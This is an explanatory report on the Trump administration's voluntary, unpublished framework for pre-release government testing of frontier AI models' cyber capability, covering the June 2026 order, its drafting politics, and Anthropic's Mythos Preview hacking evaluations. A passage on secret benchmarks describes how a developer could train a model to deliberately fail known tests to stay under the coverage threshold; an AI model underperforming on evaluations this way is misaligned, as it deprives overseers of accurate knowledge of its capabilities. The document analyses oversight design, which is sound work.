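# The Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing frontier AI models (August 2026)

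## How an administration opposed to AI rules came to draft some

In early August 2026, news outlets reported that President Donald Trump's administration had drafted rules for government review of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models before their release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (the June order), had set a deadline of August 1, and a White House official told Semafor that the work had finished on schedule (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The rules are a voluntary framework, so developers can choose whether to submit a model. Officials presented it to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies at a closed meeting on August 4, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The day before the meeting, Gizmodo could not say whether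 or when the framework would be published (*Trump Admin Has the Concept of a Plan for AI Safety Rules*). A day later, three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Trump began his second term by abolishing the federal government's testing requirements for AI. The reversal took about eighteen months, and most of it happened during eight weeks in spring 2026.

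### Frontier models and cyber capability

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so last year's frontier model is ordinary today. Developers make such a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on text, computer code and other material. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

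How a government can review a model depends partly on whether the developer publishes its weights. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are proprietary, meaning that the companies keep the weights on systems they control and sell access. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can add safeguards, cut off customers or withdraw it. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models, so a government that wants to examine one before the public can use it must do so before publication. The August framework nevertheless exempted open-weight models for the time being, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, although officials told the industry that they were considering extending the framework to cover them.

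The government worried most about cyber capability, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, which an intruder can use to crash a machine, steal data or take control. A working method for doing so is called an exploit. Many vulnerabilities survive for years because few people have the skill to find them. A model with that skill can help defenders repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in through them. Because much depends on who gets such a model first, the government's plans came to center on early access rather than, say, a general safety standard.

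### From the repeal to Mythos

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, which required developers of the riskiest systems to share safety-test results with the government. Three days later he replaced it with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Officials in those months were scornful of concerns about AI safety. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. It also quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", on the "doomer industrial complex", a doomer being someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute,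 which tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems before similarly capable models became common.

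*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), the technical report that came out the same day, shows how abrupt the change was. Anthropic's previous best model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training could give the model a task in the evening and find a complete exploit in the morning. The report's most consequential remark may be that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills, which came with general progress in coding and reasoning. If that is right, any company that builds a model good enough at programming will also have built one capable of hacking, whether it meant to or not. A follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), lists the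 model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for its restricted release.

A company's account of its own product deserves some caution, especially when it makes the product look so powerful, but the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tested this model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, said that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended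 system. The test does support the narrower but still serious conclusion that small, poorly defended organizations were within reach of an automated attack once someone had given the model a way into the network.

The problem extended beyond Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both exceeded the institute's earlier trend lines, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

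Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, quickly called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, as O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed widening access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer. At the time, the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were now looking for ways around that label so agencies could use Mythos.

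### The reports of May 4

On May 4 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives, with formal government review of new models among the options. A White House official would not confirm the report and called talk of possible orders "speculation", according to a Reuters story carried by Arab News, *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026). The same day, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described a second plan, under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments wanted to use. One of its sources said this plan predated Mythos. Mythos therefore probably sped up work that security officials had already begun, and gave them a much stronger case against colleagues who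 worried about slowing the industry.

Sources at leading developers told Axios that they were cooperating, and Axios reported that the developers saw partnership as a way to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). On May 5, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models.

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models should reach the public only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes both this remark and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who said the administration had done a "180". Hassett's comparison with the Food and Drug Administration implied that the government could block a model's release, but the idea did not last. Susie Wiles, the White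 House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

### The signing that Trump cancelled

By the third week of May, the administration had a draft. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on May 19. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) gave Thursday, May 21, as a possible signing date. The White House invited industry leaders to the Oval Office for the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in flight.

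Trump told reporters he postponed signing the order because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He did not say which aspects he disliked.

People who spoke anonymously gave a fuller account. Sacks had left his post as czar in late March but remained influential, and he had taken part in a review of the order that same week. White House officials believed he would support it. According to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, he began raising objections on Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling the staff. Their sources said he argued that companies were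 already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary procedure might one day become mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites another worry from Politico's reporting, that the procedure would work as a de facto licensing regime, in which companies need approval in practice although no law requires it.

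Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Axios reported (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the two men and Sacks had together persuaded the White House (*Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*). Musk denied killing the order, The Standard reported (*Who killed Trump's AI order*). OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had indicated support for voluntary vetting.

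The postponement may also have had a more mundane cause. Several chief executives, invited at short notice, could not come. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) pointed to their absence, and four of Politico's sources said it was part of the reason. Both explanations could be true, but later events favor the one about substance. If attendance had been the only problem, the White House could have just set a new date, but it changed the text and then held no ceremony. It is harder to tell how much Sacks's call mattered. The most vivid description of it comes from an official on the staff he had bypassed, and another source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation" anyway.

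### What changed by June 2

The order came back within twelve days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the telephone. Trump approved a version with a shorter review period that night and signed it in private the next day. The White House said in a social media post that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

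The leaked May draft makes it unusually clear how much the objectors won. Gizmodo printed it in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has two substantive differences from the draft.

The first change cut the government's early access to a covered frontier model, the order's term for a model above a secret threshold of cyber capability, from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days". In both versions the period comes before release to other "trusted partners", meaning organizations chosen to receive the model early. Much of the press coverage wrongly described it as the period before public release. Industry officials had asked for 14 days, according to Cai and colleagues, so 30 was a compromise, though much nearer to their figure than to the government's.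 The cut helped companies competing to release models quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, conceded that a lab that took part would ship later than one that did not, and cited a recent stretch in which developers had released six models in three months.

The other change concerns the Commerce Department. The draft told the lead agencies to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. The signed order tells them to consult "the Secretary of Commerce, through the Director" of that institute. Commerce had been struggling with the intelligence agencies for control of model testing, according to Washington Post reporting that Kahn summarizes. The new wording added its secretary to the officials to be consulted, but the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure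 Security Agency kept the lead, as in May.

BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, also lists these two differences as the notable ones, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the texts "nearly identical". The comparison also shows that some of the reporting on June 2 was wrong. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the cancelled version as having "stricter requirements", and repeated a source's claim that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework and pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. The May draft was already voluntary and contained that clause, word for word. Sacks may well have won those points in an earlier round of drafting, but he cannot have done so between May 21 and June 2.

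Politico called the shorter window the AI industry's "latest victory", and Semafor repeated the description in *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vance's counsel, considered the victory minor, saying that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The order's wording supports Cooksey's view. Sacks had warned Trump that a voluntary procedure could become mandatory, and the twelve days of redrafting did nothing to make that less likely.

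## What the June order asks for and what is known of the August framework

The June order takes up three pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Section 3, which is less than a page long, covers the framework and specified what officials had to produce by August 1. Few people have read the framework, so this section is the firmest evidence about it.

### Section 3 of the order

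Section 3 of the June order gave three officials 60 days to do two jobs. The officials were the Treasury secretary; the defense secretary, whom the order calls the secretary of war, acting through the director of the NSA; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA, part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive government networks. CISA helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks.

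One job was classified benchmarking, in which the government measures models' cyber capability on a secret, fixed set of tasks so that it can compare their scores. The officials also had to choose the threshold above which a model counts as covered. The order contains no number, sample task or further definition. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists the missing definition among the gaps for lawmakers. The briefing also notes that the order provided no new money and left unclear which organizations would do technical work such as building the benchmark.

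The director of the NSA is usually said to decide whether a particular model is over the threshold, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads the order that way. The wording is slightly less certain, because the sentence that gives the director "such a determination" comes straight after the clause about determining the threshold. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order leaves open who applies it to each model. The difference is probably small in practice, since whoever sets a secret threshold is also best placed to apply it. The director has to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

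The other job was to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer should be able to ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it is due to go to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use are supposed to govern that access. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

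The partners matter because the order is mainly about defense, and early access gives them time to repair their own systems. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that should get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Because the framework is voluntary, section 3 sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. It also has no procedure for when testers find something alarming.

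Section 3 ends with a clause that bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" covering the development or release of AI models. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws, so the clause is narrower than a ban on licensing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force two Anthropic models offline. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the order alone if, say, the government kept its model for 45 days.

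### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Alder, has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It plans to give the model to a few outside partners on March 1, 2027, and launch it publicly on April 12.

On January 4, Alder asks the government whether the model is covered. The order names no office to contact and sets no deadline for an answer. If the government takes three weeks, Alder learns on January 25 that its model is above the threshold. It may not learn by how much, because the order has officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order attaches its confidentiality and security rules to the government's access to covered models, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether it is covered. Presumably the framework deals with this, perhaps by applying the same protections from first contact.

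Alder gives the government access to the model on January 30, 30 days before March 1. Because 30 days is the maximum, Alder could have offered ten instead, starting on February 19. Government testers examine the model during February while Alder and officials draw up a list of partners, perhaps a regional bank, a hospital chain and a water utility.

The partners receive the model on March 1 and have 42 days to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. The public launch on April 12 comes 72 days after the government first got access and 98 days after Alder's first inquiry.

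If the testers conclude in February that the model can break into hospital networks, they may ask Alder to wait, but nothing in section 3 compels it to. If Alder instead plans to release the model straight to the public, with no partner stage, the order gives no date to count back from. Officials could sensibly use the public launch date, but only if the framework provides for that, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

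### Two common misreadings

The order ties the end of the 30-day window to "other trusted partners", but many accounts wrongly tie it to public release. Forlini describes a window before "public release", and Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, describes one that ends when models launch. The summary line of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also describes companies sharing previews before release to the public. The Congressional Research Service and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) both give the end point correctly.

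If the common version were right, Alder would hand over its model on March 13, 30 days before the launch. Its partners would already have been using the model for 12 days, so the government could not use its findings to help choose them. Under the order's actual wording, the government gets the model before the partners do, and its head start over the public varies with how long the developer waits between releasing to partners and releasing to everyone else. The two readings have the same result only for a company that releases to partners and the public on the same day.

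The framework could count the days differently from the order. The fullest account of its contents, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), refers to a 30-day "pre-release" review, which is consistent with either way of counting.

The order neither forbids publishing the framework nor, as Axios pointed out, requires it. The word "classified" occurs once in section 3, where it describes the benchmarking process, and the paragraph on the framework does not use it. On August 3, Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, correctly distinguished the benchmarks and thresholds, which were classified, from the framework, which was unclassified but not public.

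The White House official who defended the secrecy that day did not claim that the order required it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official says that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But in court in October, the government cited the exemption for classified material, among others, as grounds for withholding the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Somebody may have classified all or part of the document, but the June order itself did not classify it.

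### August 3 to 7

PYMNTS's *White House to Present AI Oversight Framework to Tech Giants Tuesday*, citing The Information, reports that officials had been taking feedback since June and shared a draft with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late July, before the deadline. In joint comments, the three companies asked to continue A/B testing without government interference during development. In A/B testing, a developer gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The White House accepted the request, according to Campus Technology, which cites Politico.

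On Monday, August 3, the White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". An official gave CBS News similar confirmation but no details of the contents. Five people told The Information that the administration had invited company staff to review the "completed version" at the White House the next day. But Gizmodo, summarizing the August 3 news, referred to a "preliminary draft". After the meeting, Forlini called the document the "current draft" and said it was unclear whether the text was final.

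There is good evidence that a finished text existed. Bot Mutiny reports that the copy the government later listed in court is seven pages long and dated July 31, one day before the deadline. In September, sources told Axios that companies had marked up a draft and that officials then presented a final copy in early August (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

Officials had probably completed a text that met the order's deadline before they had a process that a company like Alder could use. Some people familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that companies had received little guidance on how the framework would work, and others replied that it would change as the technology developed. More than a week after the deadline, Campus Technology reported that the White House was still deciding what CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would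 do in the reviews.

On the morning of August 4, Semafor reported that, according to its sources, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. This seems to contradict several accounts of edits to the July draft from three of those companies, though the sources may have meant the final version.

The meeting took place that Tuesday. The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted it, according to The Information, and Axios described staff-level meetings at the White House. Gizmodo had reported that the industry's "top brass" would gather in the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, which appears to be a misunderstanding. None of the three reports says Cairncross attended.

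Google attended in addition to the companies Forlini named, according to Mitchell and Nolan. The companies may not all have heard the same things. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Axios refers to "meetings", so there may have been separate sessions for different groups. Axios reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, and that the companies have essentially had to work from memory.

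People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials also told the companies they would not publish the framework. In the same meeting, officials promised a public event later in August to promote it. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about the event or why it was keeping the text private. The text was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

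It is unclear whether the companies committed to anything on August 4. Nolan wrote two days later that those at the meeting had agreed to the proposed arrangement. Campus Technology reported on August 12 that the White House had announced no agreements and that no participant had publicly described a final one. They could both be right if the companies raised no objection but signed nothing. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, which led to the lawsuit.

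### What each reported feature rests on

No named administration official describes the framework's contents in any of these reports. The White House official who spoke anonymously on August 3 discussed the deadline and the next steps, not the rules. Information about the contents comes from the text of the order, the recollections of unnamed people, and the conclusions reporters have drawn from both.

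| Feature | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests and a threshold, with the determination left to the NSA director | Order text | White House |
| Government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Order text | White House |
| Developer and government choose the trusted partners together | Order text | White House |
| No authority for mandatory licensing | Order text | White House |
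| Framework complete by August 1 | Unnamed White House official | Axios |
| A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks | Unnamed sources | Axios |
| Open-weight models exempt for now | Unnamed sources | Axios, Mitchell |
| High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model | Unnamed sources | Axios |
| Review by officials from several offices | Unnamed sources | Axios |
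| Preference for models close to public release | Unnamed sources | Axios |
| A/B testing continues without interference | Politico's reporting, secondhand | Campus Technology |
| No process for companies to report incidents publicly | Unnamed sources | Axios |
| Developers' own staff face limits on using the model during review | Inference | Nolan |

The features reported by unnamed sources are plausible, and Axios had more than one source for the main ones. But only a few people were briefed, none could take a copy away, and different outlets may have spoken to the same people. Agreement between two articles is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

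Even if the sources remembered the framework's definition of a covered model correctly, it differs from the order's. The order covers a model if its measured cyber capability reaches a threshold. The reported definition refers to "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and Axios found that the framework clearly defines neither. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The two definitions could work together if companies used the looser one to judge when to come forward and the secret tests then determined which models were covered. Even then, a model might lead the world in designing proteins, which could worry security officials for other reasons, but be mediocre at hacking. The reported wording might cover such a model even though the order's threshold would exclude it.

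The last row of the table depends on one ambiguous phrase. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to suggest that a developer's own staff would face restrictions on using its unreleased model. If so, the framework would cover the use of powerful models inside the companies that build them, which many governance proposals have overlooked.

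The order suggests a less dramatic reading. It makes insider-risk rules a condition of the government's access, obviously to protect a company's model from theft or misuse by someone in the government. Limits and logs for federal employees would be an ordinary way to do that. This reading seems more likely, but no outsider can be sure without the text.

The preference for nearly finished models is easier to understand. Further training can change what a model can do, so a test of an early version may reveal little about the product customers eventually get. Testing the final version is more informative but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find. In Alder's case, a serious problem discovered on February 20 would leave nine days before the partners expect the model.

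### What outsiders could not learn

Some of the gaps follow from the order and would remain even if the White House published the framework. The tests are classified, and the threshold is set through the same classified process, so outsiders cannot learn which tasks a model faces or how well it must do to count as covered. Campus Technology points out that a company choosing between two reviewed models will not know which tests the government ran, what result it considered acceptable, or how the models compare.

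The procedure was also unclear, even to invited companies. Five weeks after the meeting, sources told Axios that they still did not know how to engage the government or who would review the models. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in George W. Bush's White House, told Mitchell that no one had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on August 3 to ask which agencies would decide that a model was a national security risk, what standards they would use, and what recourse companies would have, Gioino reports.

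It is also unclear who would hold copies of a model under review. The order uses the word "access", which a developer can give without handing over the weights, by letting testers use the model on the developer's own computers. The reports of high-security storage could equally describe that arrangement or a government facility with its own copy. The difference is large for a company whose main asset is a set of weights. The order leaves the rules on how the government may use a model and what it must keep confidential to the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, may use a model for anything besides testing it, or whether officials must give up their access after the 30 days.

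Conner listed access to the framework itself among the open questions. Companies that were not at the August meeting had the least information, and people familiar with the meeting told Semafor that the industry was concerned these companies might not opt in because they know too little about the framework. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, according to Nolan. Axios' sources said the framework is likely to exclude many developers of less advanced systems, who would then probably never need to submit one.

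The administration had also not said who the trusted partners were, or whether a foreign government could be one. The European Union declined to comment to Axios about this, and the United Kingdom did not respond. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government on its own initiative. The answer matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models, as it did with Mythos Preview in the spring. If the institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it may have to wait up to 30 days while American officials look at a model. It might not see the model until its public release if the framework excludes foreign governments altogether.

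## The administration's case for a voluntary, confidential framework

No official has published a full defense of the framework. The administration's reasons appear in the June order, its accompanying fact sheet, and remarks by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, at a security conference in Las Vegas on August 4, the day company staff went to the White House. These sources contain much more about why the framework is voluntary than about why it is confidential.

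The June order opens by crediting America's lead in AI to its industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also accepts that advanced models create national security problems that agencies have to handle together. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand" with companies. A more modest summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says an "early look" at certain powerful models would make the government more aware of possible risks.

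Some supporters outside government liked the voluntary approach because they distrust the government. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction", according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. He welcomed that the order was voluntary, but worried that its vague rules for choosing models and trusted partners could let an administration punish companies it was in conflict with. He was commenting on the order in June, so his support does not extend to the August decision to withhold the framework.

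The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that the administration did not need coercive power. CAISI was already testing models by agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024. The institute feared that officials who could block a model's release would demand political concessions for allowing it.

### Speed and room to change

Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would "strangle" the industry and be obsolete 48 hours after it was completed. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information, so that a network of contacts would already exist when a breach occurred. The order leaves room for this flexibility by telling officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmark. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary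 Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) presumes that "maintain" is there so the tests can be updated as frontier models advance.

Another argument for a voluntary framework is that it could start sooner, though officials do not seem to have made it. The order allowed 60 days. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without existing statutory authority or a new law, and the courts would have stopped an attempt. Legislation is slow, and even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory testing, has warned that AI could change beyond recognition in the years Congress needs to legislate, as Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Since Mythos Preview had already arrived in April, some cooperation in August may well have been more useful than a statute two years later.

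Cairncross's argument is strong against a law that fixes the technical details, but much weaker against one that requires testing and lets an agency choose the tasks and thresholds, because the agency could update them as often as the NSA updates its benchmark. CIO Dive (2026) paraphrases him as criticizing an "overly prescriptive" regime, which is easier to defend than the words other outlets quoted. His supporters could fairly reply that agencies take months to change formal rules and then have to defend them in court, but a statute could exempt the tests themselves from that procedure.

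The framework's speed was also partly theoretical, because companies were still unsure in September how to use it. The government could already act without a new law, as it did in June when it used export controls on Anthropic. Those controls could take a model offline, but they did not give officials a routine way to test one.

### The race with China

Trump made the second argument himself in May, when he cited America's lead over China as a reason for cancelling the signing. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea (Roll Call, 2026). A source told Axios that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed alongside Sacks for the clause against mandatory licensing.

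The worry is that a mandatory review could delay a model's release if the reviewers are short of staff or want another round of tests, while Chinese competitors continue to release theirs. A voluntary review with a 30-day limit caps that delay, and a company that finds even 30 days too long can decline.

However, a company can train its next model while officials test the finished one, so a delayed release mainly deprives it of a few weeks of sales and user feedback. No official quoted in these sources has estimated how much those weeks would reduce the American lead. As Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded, a voluntary system puts a company that takes part behind one that does not, whereas a mandatory system would make every American developer wait.

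The voluntary approach also did not prevent delays. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. News came on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration could fairly reply that twelve days is short for any licensing agency. Still, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that executives thought it would be risky to bypass the review, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterward.

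Competition with China is also a poor reason for confidentiality. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argues that unclear rules slow competition. A startup that cannot find out whether the framework would cover its model has to plan for a delay that may not happen.

### Keeping the tests secret

The June order classifies the benchmarking process without giving a reason, and no official seems to have given one publicly. Mitchell reports that unnamed defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still evolving. Campus Technology argues that publishing detailed tests of offensive hacking could help criminals or foreign governments assess and improve their own systems. For example, if a published task required a model to break into a certain kind of industrial controller, attackers could train their own models on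 it.

The way AI testing works suggests a second argument for confidentiality. Developers can train a model on test questions they know, or do so by accident when the questions appear in text collected from the web. The score then reflects memory as well as skill. This usually makes a model look better than it is, but here a developer might prefer a low score, because the government gets up to 30 days of access to a covered model before partners can have it. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them and stay under the threshold. Keeping the tasks secret makes both kinds of distortion harder.

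These are good reasons to classify the tests, but not the framework. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". An attacker would learn very little about hacking from the name of the office that receives models, the deadline for an answer or the rules on confidentiality. The UK's AI Security Institute published Mythos Preview's scores and a general description of the tests, so governments can disclose some results too. The American government may have been moving toward publishing less. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

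The claim that the document is still evolving is the weaker of the two defenses Mitchell heard. Agencies often publish drafts and revise them later, and companies need to keep rereading a framework that changes often. Complete secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the fact sheet, which describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models". Companies can do that only if the government shares the tests with them in confidence.

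### A head start for defenders

The fourth argument is the best, and officials made it most fully. Cairncross said the government wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible". After a model finds a vulnerability, someone has to confirm it, the software's maker has to write a patch to fix it, and every organization that uses the software has to install the patch. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. If attackers and defenders received a powerful new model at the same time, the attackers would probably have the advantage for the first month.

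Early access gives the defenders that month. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and known as Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check them and decide which patches come first. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, praised it at the Las Vegas conference, saying it would allow reporting of vulnerabilities on a scale that older systems had not needed to handle. The Congressional Research Service also thought that a review before release could catch vulnerabilities and potential abuse earlier.

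How much this helps depends on how long the partners have a model before the public does. The order caps the government's own window at 30 days but sets no minimum for the partners, so a developer could comply and give a rural hospital only two days. Even with six weeks, a small utility may not have the staff to install the patches. The Congressional Research Service said the benefit depends on timely threat information that operators can act on, and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

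The administration has a good argument for involving the government: the order is also meant to help small organizations, such as rural hospitals, that a developer might overlook. A skeptic could object that companies can give defenders access on their own. Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to outside defenders, and on the day Trump signed the order, the company said it had added another 150 organizations. But its early partners included big technology companies and banks.

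The NSA's role is harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks may have reason to keep a vulnerability secret. The order does not expressly require the NSA to pass what it finds to the clearinghouse. The unpublished framework might require this. If it does, the administration could answer the objection by releasing that part.

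### The exemption for open-weight models

All of this assumes that defenders get access to a dangerous model before attackers do. The framework exempted open-weight models, so it did not arrange early access to those for defenders. Several outlets reported the exemption within a day of the August 4 meeting. Ramkumar reported that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art skills in cybersecurity and hacking would be expected to submit them. That description ties "state-of-the-art" to cyber capability, as the order does, and is narrower than the definition Axios' sources remembered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

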